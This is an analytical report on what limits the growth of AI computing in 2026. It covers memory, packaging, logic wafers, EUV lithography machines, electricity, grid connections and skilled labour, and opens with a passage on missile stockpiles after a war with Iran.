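The shortage did not stop the war with Iran. In April CSIS judged that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the war, mainly because it was using them much more slowly. Within a week of the first barrages, Iranian drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile launches by 90 per cent, and American aircraft were switching to short-range bombs. Still, President Trump reportedly called off a major attack in July because of a lack of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump has called reports of low stocks "treasonous" and described supplies of "Mid to High Grade Ammunition" as virtually unlimited. The Council agrees that ordinary bombs and shells are plentiful, but they can't replace interceptors.

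CSIS is more worried about a war with China. Missiles, unlike chips, can be used only once, so the United States would enter another war in the next few years with only the missiles left over from the war with Iran and the few delivered since. Cancian and Park call this a "window of vulnerability". They expect it to last several years until stocks return to prewar levels, and several more until they reach the levels that planners want. The war with Iran worsened a shortage that already existed. CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* describes war games in which American forces ran out of some long-range missiles in less than a week of fighting over Taiwan.

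It is much harder to say whether the shortage makes such a war more likely. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, warns of a "dangerous moment" in which rivals may doubt that the United States can deter them. Cancian and Park think American combat experience may preserve deterrence in the meantime, since China last fought a war in 1979 and did badly. Chinese planners can estimate how long the shortage will last, because the Pentagon publishes many delivery schedules in its budget documents.

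## Which parts of an AI chip are scarce, and how fast can their output grow?

In 2025, supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging limited how many AI chips the industry could make. By the autumn of 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the processors, was also short of capacity to make them, and the largest memory makers expected a worse shortage in 2027. Yet AI chip output has grown much faster than missile production. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. AI chips are scarce because demand has grown even faster.

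### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip is an assembly of several smaller chips. Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, then cuts it into pieces called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Defects ruin some dies, so a fab can increase output without new machines by improving its yield, the share of dies that work. Generations of the manufacturing process have names such as 5nm and 3nm, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that pack circuits more tightly.

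Logic dies need a constant flow of data, which ordinary memory can't supply fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM, the usual working memory of computers, stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, compared with 64 to 128 gigabytes for ordinary memory along the same stretch of the processor's edge. HBM is therefore 20 to 40 times as fast in the same space. But a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

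TSMC then joins the memory to the logic, mostly with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a layer with very fine wiring, then fixes that layer to a substrate, a small laminated board that carries power and signals between the chips and the rest of the computer. Substrates can also run short. In September, Wu (2026) reported in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that their manufacturers were waiting less for materials than for machines.

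Few companies can do any of this. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 per cent of it, which leaves customers it turns away with almost no alternative. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to between two and three equal companies, while the use of frontier models scores only about 1,150.

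### The input that runs out first

Like a bicycle, an AI chip needs its parts in fixed proportions, so the binding constraint sets output. Suppose one chip takes two logic dies, eight memory stacks and one slot on a packaging line. If L, H and P are the monthly supplies of each, the number of finished chips is

Q = min(L/2, H/8, P)

| Input | Needed per chip | Monthly supply | Enough for | Share used |
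|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 1,000 | 500 chips | 60% |
| Memory stacks | 8 | 2,400 | 300 chips | 100% |
| Packaging slots | 1 | 350 | 350 chips | 86% |

Memory limits output here to 300 chips. With a quarter more memory, output would rise only to 350, where packaging would become the limit. As the last column shows, the bottleneck is the input that chipmakers use up completely, so an observer can identify it without seeing anyone's order book.

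### What ran short in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic output, meaning wafers from the 3nm to 5nm generations.

Nobody publishes these numbers, so Epoch AI estimated them from financial reports. It divided each designer's revenue from AI chips by an estimated price to get the number sold, and added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then multiplied by the amount of each part in a chip to estimate how much the four companies used.

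The researchers then estimated the world's total supply. For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price and allowed for other manufacturers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. They used Micron's estimates of the HBM market to value HBM supply at about $31.6 billion. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so for CoWoS they used outside analysts' figures and arrived at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

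A fab finishes a logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The logic in chips shipped during 2025 therefore came from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and Epoch AI shifted the supply figures to account for these lags. Otherwise, it would have compared the chips with later, larger supplies and understated their shares.

Many of these inputs are informed guesses, so Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, described in *AI Chip Components*. A computer picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain number, such as a yield or a wafer price, then calculates the shares. It repeats this 10,000 times. The estimate is the median result, and the range of the middle 90 per cent of results shows the uncertainty.

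If the true value of an input, such as TSMC's yield, lies outside its assumed range, all 10,000 simulated results are off. Sales figures are also a poor guide to chip numbers in quarters when a company sells two generations at once. In about 5 per cent of the simulated cases, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced, which is impossible. But the annual results agree with several independent estimates. The model also leaves an unusually large amount of HBM unaccounted for in late 2024, which is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it then, ahead of US export controls.

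AI companies would use most HBM and CoWoS even in a glut, because both exist largely for AI chips, so a high share does not by itself prove a shortage. Buyers and sellers provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* quotes a Micron executive who in December 2025 called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" he had seen in 25 years. The shares help explain why it was hard to fix. AI companies could get more advanced logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones, computers and other products, who used most of them, but AI companies were already using nearly all the HBM and CoWoS.

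### Packaging and logic in 2026

Packaging capacity has expanded quickly. The table uses Epoch AI's figures up to 2025. Later figures come from *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney that cites equipment makers in TSMC's supply chain.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
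| 2026 (expected in July) | Over 130,000 |
| 2027 (target) | About 200,000 or more |

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity almost doubled in 2025 and was on course to almost double again in 2026, though TSMC had originally planned to reach only 110,000 wafers that year. Builders at its new plants were working almost around the clock. According to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), the machines for a packaging line take at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC can therefore respond to a shortage within about a year.

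Demand remained high, and in July TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). By September, TSMC was also short of 3nm and 2nm capacity, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

Logic was therefore no longer easy to obtain. As early as January, TSMC's managers told investors that their own wafer supply, more than electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to a summary of the call in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. One reason is that AI chips are moving to 3nm, which in 2025 mostly served Apple. In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis figures in which Nvidia alone takes around 70 per cent of 3nm capacity by 2027. Logic was also harder to obtain than the 12 per cent share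 that Epoch AI found for 2025 suggested, because TSMC favours customers with steady demand, such as makers of ordinary processors, over the highest bidder. When Google asked for more wafers late in 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026, according to Patel, who admits that he pieced parts of this story together himself.

To catch up with demand, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget in July to between $60 billion and $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It is adding three 3nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting 5nm machines to 3nm work in the meantime. Conversion adds some 3nm capacity sooner but reduces 5nm output. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation, build the fabs and reach high output. The finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion plans, because TSMC arranges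 its machines with suppliers well in advance. That makes the plans credible, but they may not satisfy demand.

The war with Iran also disrupted supplies of helium, which fabs use for cooling. Qatar is a major producer. There is little sign that this held back chip output. More than four months after the war began, TSMC's managers did not mention helium in their prepared remarks, and they expected revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 per cent in 2026.

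### The memory shortage

Memory may stay scarce for longer than packaging. Samsung expects the shortage to be more severe in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). The chief executive of SK Hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). By October, his company was warning that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

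Both companies benefit when customers believe this, because worried buyers more readily accept long, binding contracts. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its memory capacity into binding multi-year agreements, and SK Hynix has already committed over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has also warned that 2027 could be worse, as Fan reported in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (2026). Intel has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it sells processors for notebook computers and expensive memory hurts its customers.

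The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell disagrees, and expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expands, with a possible downturn in 2029, according to Chiang's *Sigmaintell* (2026). Construction times support the more pessimistic forecasts, at least for 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for several years. They started again only some months after prices rose, and a fab takes about two years to build. Patel therefore expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, manufacturers have almost nowhere to put more machines, even if they can buy them. Some have looked for existing buildings instead, and Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chips.

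In the meantime AI companies get more memory mainly by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, which doesn't increase total output. Patel says about 1.1 billion smartphones are now sold a year, and his firm projects that sales could fall to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. That would free less memory for AI than one might expect, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up as much wafer as three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the cheap phones that disappear first don't contain much.

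### The machines that print the chips

Further up the supply chain, new fabs for the most advanced logic and memory need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million and contains parts from many specialist suppliers. Its light source fires a laser three times at each tin droplet in a stream, and about 18 precisely curved mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss direct the light. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

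Patel thinks these machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He measures capacity in gigawatts, the electrical power that a data centre full of chips can draw. A gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, requires about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. With the other wafers, the total comes to roughly 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so the calculation is:

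75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes per machine per year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines for each gigawatt produced per year

Patel rounds the number of ASML machines needed per gigawatt of AI chips to 3.5. Chipmakers already own 250 to 300 of these machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even under aggressive expansion. That would bring the total to about 700 machines in 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips.

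The 700 machines could make 200 gigawatts of new chips every year, while chips from earlier years kept working. That figure assumes that every machine makes AI chips, which Patel says won't happen. If half did, the limit would be 100 gigawatts a year, which is still more than the total capacity of the world's AI data centres in late 2025, when they had only tens of gigawatts. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. Four developers building at that rate would need all 700 machines, leaving none to make chips for phones or other computers.

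The growth rates are more worrying for AI developers than the total. On Patel's figures, the number of machines will rise about two and a half times in five years, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been rising that much every year. The industry has made up the difference partly by giving AI a larger share of its wafers and partly by improving the chips. AI used 12 per cent of advanced logic in 2025, so its share can grow at most about eightfold. If sales of computing power kept their pace and chips stopped improving, in a little over two years AI would need as much advanced logic as the whole industry made in 2025. If performance per chip instead kept growing at its long-run rate of 1.6 times a year, without extra silicon, that would take nearly five years. AI would therefore reach the limit somewhere between late 2027 and 2030, or somewhat later once new fabs open, which is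 broadly consistent with Patel's dates.

ASML keeps making its EUV machines faster, though Dylan Patel leaves this out for simplicity. Memory makers also hope to stack DRAM cells vertically by about 2030, which would yield far more memory from each EUV pass. Dwarkesh Patel asked why the industry couldn't go back to 7nm chips, which older machines can print. Dylan Patel answered that 7nm chips would fall further behind than their arithmetic speed suggests, because a large model runs on hundreds of chips and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. He cited a task on which Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper ones. But both use the same generation of manufacturing process, so most of that gain came from better design and networking, and some of it might carry over to a new 7nm chip. Dylan Patel conceded that developers may turn to 7nm chips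 if they become desperate enough.

### Why suppliers hold back

The 3.5 ASML machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs around $50 billion, so AI companies could afford to pay ASML much more. Akimitsu similarly argues that scarce inputs are generally such a small part of the final cost that losing them threatens buyers more than a price rise would. HBM is an exception, as it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Yet ASML has raised its prices only in line with improvements in its machines, and neither it nor Zeiss has tried to expand as fast as possible.

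Suppliers are cautious about expanding because they remember earlier gluts. A fab has to stay busy for years to pay for itself, and its owner still has to cover its costs if demand falls after it opens. Patel describes how this caution adds up along the supply chain. AI developers think they need a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and some of its suppliers plan for only half, because Nvidia and its suppliers doubt their customers' forecasts.

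SK Hynix has been cautious about adding capacity during the boom. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, about $62 billion, on sales of 104.6 trillion. The minimum it plans to spend on capacity in all of 2026, 40 trillion won, is less than half that quarter's profit. It also intends to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of this comes from a one-off gain on an investment.

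This caution is reasonable. Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) reports that investors were already asking by July whether new capacity would cause a glut. Howell's CSIS analysis, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026), also raises the risk of overcapacity. In late October SK Hynix's shares were worth about half their mid-year peak, even after record results. Long contracts reduce the risk to chipmakers by moving some of it to buyers. The Admiralty's assurances persuaded the makers of gun mountings to expand in 1909 in much the same way. Even with such contracts, a fab takes two to three years to build, though packaging machines arrive in less than a year.

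### Growth despite the shortage

Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that constraints on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the growth of training before 2030, as long as investment holds. The record so far supports this. Shortages of HBM, packaging and logic have followed one another or overlapped since 2023, yet new AI computing capacity has doubled about every nine months since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the TPUs Google shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

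The judgement that growth can continue does not rule out much slower growth, which would probably follow if EUV machines became the limit. A developer can also enlarge its biggest training run even when the total supply of chips is growing slowly, by taking chips from other work. A shortage could therefore limit what companies offer their customers for some time before it limited training.

Continued investment looks less certain than the new factories. Investors sold SK Hynix shares because they feared that delays in building data centres and doubts about returns would slow AI spending. The Bank of Korea has estimated that spending cuts by American technology companies could leave South Korea's exports up to $100 billion below earlier forecasts. Such cuts would end the memory shortage early, but suppliers would postpone new fabs and AI computing would grow more slowly than it had during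 the shortage.

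## Do electricity, construction and skilled workers set a tighter limit than chips?

Electricity delayed some American data centres in 2026, but it probably limited AI computing less than chips did. Although a gas turbine takes longer to arrive than memory or a packaging machine, developers can often get power some other way, and they have almost no substitute for an advanced chip. Electricity could become the tighter limit from 2027, when the American grid is likely to run out of spare capacity. The effect of worker shortages is harder to judge because there are few good measurements.

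### From chips to gigawatts

Before a chip can run, a power station has to generate electricity, high-voltage lines have to carry it to the site, and transformers have to lower the voltage. The building also needs a cooling system, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. AI racks now commonly exceed that, so operators pipe liquid to the chips.

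A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs up to 700 watts for each chip. If the rest of the servers and the network use as much again, the computing equipment draws up to 1,400 watts per chip. To account for cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually adds 20 per cent for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 40 per cent for others.

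100,000 × 1,400 W = 140 MW for the computing equipment

140 MW × 1.2 = 168 MW for the whole site

With the higher overhead, the site needs 196 MW. At 168 MW, the chips use 42 per cent of the power, close to the 40 per cent in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 600,000 H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, gets slightly more computing power per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, it has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s on 1.1 gigawatts.

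The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 per cent a year, so an operator who replaced every chip after three years could run 2.7 times as much computing on the same electricity supply. But sales of AI computing power have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The electricity that each year's new chips need therefore still grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, doubling roughly every 14 months.

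### Waiting for equipment

Power equipment now takes about twice as long to arrive as it used to, or longer. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports waits of three to four years for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, up from a historical norm of about 18 months. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on findings from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports similar waits of five years for a gas turbine and two to three for a transformer, and one to two years for high-end memory.

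| What a project needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 3 to 5 years |
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years |
| Complete gas power plant | 4 years or more |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 55 months (median in 2023) |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years |
| Construction of a large data centre | 1 to 2 years |

Manufacturers of this equipment are as cautious about adding capacity as memory makers are. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, but the IEA expects manufacturers to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones.

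The wait for a grid connection has a different cause, a backlog of applications. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes how grid operators study each new power plant or large customer, mostly in order of application, to see whether it would overload any lines. Applying costs little, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests submitted since 2000, and a withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. The median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

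In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 gigawatts. The highest demand it has ever served is about 85 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis attributes 311 gigawatts of the requests to phantom data centres. The total requested is therefore a poor measure of demand, although the queue delays the real projects in it.

Even without the queue, supply is getting tight. Grid operators plan around firm capacity, the power they can count on when demand peaks. A solar farm adds little of it on a grid that is most strained after sunset. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add barely 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year for now, against 21 gigawatts of new data centres in 2026 alone. They forecast that spare capacity will fall below zero in 2027, which means that reserves will be smaller than the rules require, not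 that there will be blackouts. PJM, the largest American grid operator, has already missed its reserve target for 2027–28. Its auction secured about 134.5 gigawatts, some 6.5 gigawatts too few.

### Getting power without waiting for the grid

The fastest way around a limited grid connection is to generate power on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Developers have proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site power worldwide, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, nearly all of it in the United States.

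On-site power needs more spare generating capacity than the grid because a single site cannot draw on other power plants when a generator fails. The IEA estimates that on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to American data centres by 2030, and that developers would have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they use, according to Energy Central's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. AI companies reduce the spare capacity they need by tolerating more interruptions. Conventional data centres have a target of running 99.999 per cent of the time, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's AI data centres have a target of 99 per cent, or up to 88 hours of downtime, and have no backup generators.

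Batteries can cover short peaks in demand and smooth the sudden swings that training causes, but they can't replace a power station. S&P Global (2026) lists battery projects at xAI's sites and at Stargate Abilene, the Oracle data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses. In March, Michigan regulators approved storage contracts of nearly 1.4 gigawatts to help power another Oracle data centre.

A data centre can also agree to use less power when the grid is busiest. Grid operators build for peaks that last only a few hours a year, and in 2024, 42 per cent of ERCOT's capacity sat idle half the time. The IEA's annual electricity report lists flexible connections among the measures that could free significant capacity on existing grids, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. The cost to a developer is small, and far less than the cost of waiting two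 years for a firm connection. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. If its owner writes that off over five years, an hour of complete shutdown wastes about $800,000 of equipment, and 50 such hours a year waste $40 million.

Some developers build abroad instead. Epoch AI projected that a site in Malaysia would have the computing power of about 490,000 H100s by October 2026, and that OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates would reach about 2 million by the start of 2028. The Emirati site is in a region at war, and Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

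### Could power cap American growth?

In CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, Maryam Cope argues that "power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on new AI computing in the United States. CSIS is the think tank that estimated the missile stocks. Cope's proposed law is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by how efficiently the whole system uses it. She therefore wants the federal government to treat power for AI as emergency infrastructure.

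Cope is right that efficiency and power matter together, as the growth rates above show. But her evidence that power is already the tighter limit is mostly company statements, including a warning from ASML that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability". Executives who want faster permits and cheaper electricity have a reason to stress the problem. Cope also doesn't compare the power and the chips due to arrive, a comparison that would settle the question.

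In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts on current trends. They judge that the United States can probably build enough power infrastructure for runs of about 10 gigawatts, so energy is unlikely to stop the growth of training this decade. Runs in the upper part of their range would still not have enough power. They also list energy supply among the constraints for which evidence is limited.

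It looks doubtful that a single data centre will reach 10 gigawatts by 2030. The largest had about 1.04 gigawatts of computing equipment in November 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every ten months. At that rate, one site would reach 10 gigawatts in the summer of 2029. But the largest site that Epoch AI expects to be complete by mid-2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have only about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 3.6 that the trend implies. A developer could instead spread one training run over several sites, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

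A cap on total computing would also affect customers, since inference needs power too. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that power use by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, growing about 25 per cent a year. If hardware efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate, AI computing could then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, far below the recent 2.5. The forecast is evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't show which shortage would cause it, because the agency attributes the near-term limit to bottlenecks in both energy and chips.

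Several analysts think developers can simply pay for the power they need, and a rough calculation supports this on price. Running New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts all year takes about 9.6 million megawatt-hours. At an illustrative $100 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs just under $1 billion, compared with $7 billion a year for the site when its cost is spread over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined annual cost by about 12 per cent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt brings an AI developer tens of billions of dollars in revenue a year, so even very expensive power is worth buying.

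A high price doesn't make a turbine arrive sooner, just as it doesn't create more memory, but developers have alternatives to turbines, while TSMC's packaging has no such fallback. When the main turbine makers sold out, developers turned to fuel cells from Bloom Energy and to engines from Wärtsilä and Bergen, which also build ship engines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say this proved far easier than many had feared. They now expect on-site sources to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, much more than the IEA forecasts. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to energy companies and investors, and the 5.6 gigawatts actually under construction fits the IEA's estimate better.

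### What developers have managed to build

The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Power shortages didn't stop the largest projects in that period. The growth rate, about 3.3 times a year, is based on only ten data points, several for the same sites, and many of the estimates rely on satellite images and permits. When Epoch AI randomly varied its estimates 1,000 times to reflect their uncertainty, it got rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

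This record is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, since companies put their biggest sites where they can find power, and Epoch AI's dataset covers only about 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s around January 2028, which would put growth since 2024 at about 3.1 times a year. If Hyperion is late, the trend will look much weaker.

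Delays are common in the wider industry, though analysts disagree about how common. Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, estimated early in the year that 30 to 50 per cent of the world's new data-centre capacity planned for 2026 would not open before 2027. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts, but only about 5 was under construction. The rest had been announced but had made no further progress, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. In 2025, 26 per cent of 110 projects were late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year*. It was still a record year, with nearly 6 gigawatts opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

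The estimate soon spread as a claim that half of all data centres were delayed or cancelled. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same range from another firm, Currence. But Currence counted the same 777 projects and 190 gigawatts as Sightline, so its report does not independently confirm the estimate.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim. Their satellite images show that two of the largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction between them. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of end-2026 capacity at the big companies' own North American sites by about 1 per cent. They think most of the "delayed" projects were never realistic. For example, one developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus that would start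 operating in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site.

Other figures also suggest that Sightline undercounts new capacity. An analyst quoted in Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* estimated that Amazon had added 3.8 gigawatts in twelve months and Microsoft had added 2. Their combined 5.8 gigawatts is almost as much as Sightline counted for the entire world in 2025. The definitions may differ, but Sightline probably misses a lot of ordinary construction by experienced companies. Its estimate is more useful for judging how many announced projects will fail than for predicting how much computing capacity will be built.

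Permits can delay a project even when it has money and a customer. Oracle told investors in June that its Stargate campus in New Mexico would be ready in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029. The developers had planned two gas plants, each with emissions just under the 250 tons a year at which stricter rules apply, but state officials found that one could emit up to 521 tons. The developers switched to cleaner fuel cells in April. These still need a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. In May federal regulators opened a full review. Local bans on data centres have had much less effect so far. Four counties in Indiana have passed them, but none of the four had a data centre.

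The clearest sign of a power limit would be finished chips sitting idle for lack of a powered site. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company had this problem because too few buildings near a power supply were ready. But in January TSMC's managers still said wafers were a bigger constraint than electricity, and buyers competed for every available chip all year. Some were probably buying for sites that would open later, but most would have had little reason to pay record prices if they couldn't power the chips they already had. The two limits are close enough that a single company can run out of power while the industry as a whole is short of chips.

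### Electricians and builders

Reports of data-centre delays often mention a lack of skilled workers, but few give a figure. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* cites a shortage of 439,000 construction workers. That number matches a trade association's estimate of the extra workers that the whole American construction industry, including house and road building, would need in 2025, so it is not a count of unfilled jobs at data centres.

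Electricians and pipefitters do much of the slow final work on a site, so a shortage of them would delay it more than a shortage of general builders. In March 2025, for example, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a first 50-megawatt building in New Jersey within four months, using precast concrete and factory-assembled parts. Late deliveries added about two months. The shell then went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling systems took much longer to install and test. The building took ten or eleven months to complete, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

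Higher wages can draw electricians to a project but can't quickly increase the number of electricians. The median American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024. If a site like New Carlisle employed 5,000 workers at that wage for two years, doubling their pay would cost about $620 million, less than 2 per cent of the site's $35 billion. AI companies can therefore outbid nearly anyone for existing workers, as they do for memory. But an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts in 2026 will qualify around 2030.

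Prefabrication divides skilled work much as dilution did in 1915. Factory workers can assemble and test many copies of the same electrical unit, leaving less for electricians to do on site. The New Jersey project suggests that this saves time but does not remove the hardest work. Many states require a licensed electrician to do or supervise wiring, which limits how far a builder can divide the job.

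### Chip-factory engineers

Fabs need a different kind of expertise, and TSMC had trouble finding it in Arizona. It began building its first fab there in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying too few local workers could install the specialised equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help and to train local workers. It had also sent newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. The fab started volume production in late 2024, and TSMC soon reported yields comparable to those of its Taiwanese fabs.

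TSMC could therefore move its know-how, but it had to send experienced workers from Taiwan as well as machines. A company without such a workforce would probably take much longer. Fab work is also harder to hand to less-skilled workers than shell-making was. Machines already do most of the repetitive work, and engineers spend much of their time working out why a process has started to produce faulty chips. That takes experience of the whole process, which a short course can't provide.

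## Does a shortage of computing slow the leading AI companies?

In 2026 the shortage of computing raised the leading AI companies' costs and made them limit some customers' use, but their stock of chips still grew faster than the world's. They could do this because they used less than half of the world's AI computing and could outbid whoever wanted the rest. But if OpenAI and Anthropic keep up their recent pace, they will need nearly all new AI chips sometime between 2028 and 2030. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the total supply.

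### How much the leaders use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at about 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models that anyone can run, and uses such as robotics, video generation and choosing which posts people see on social media.

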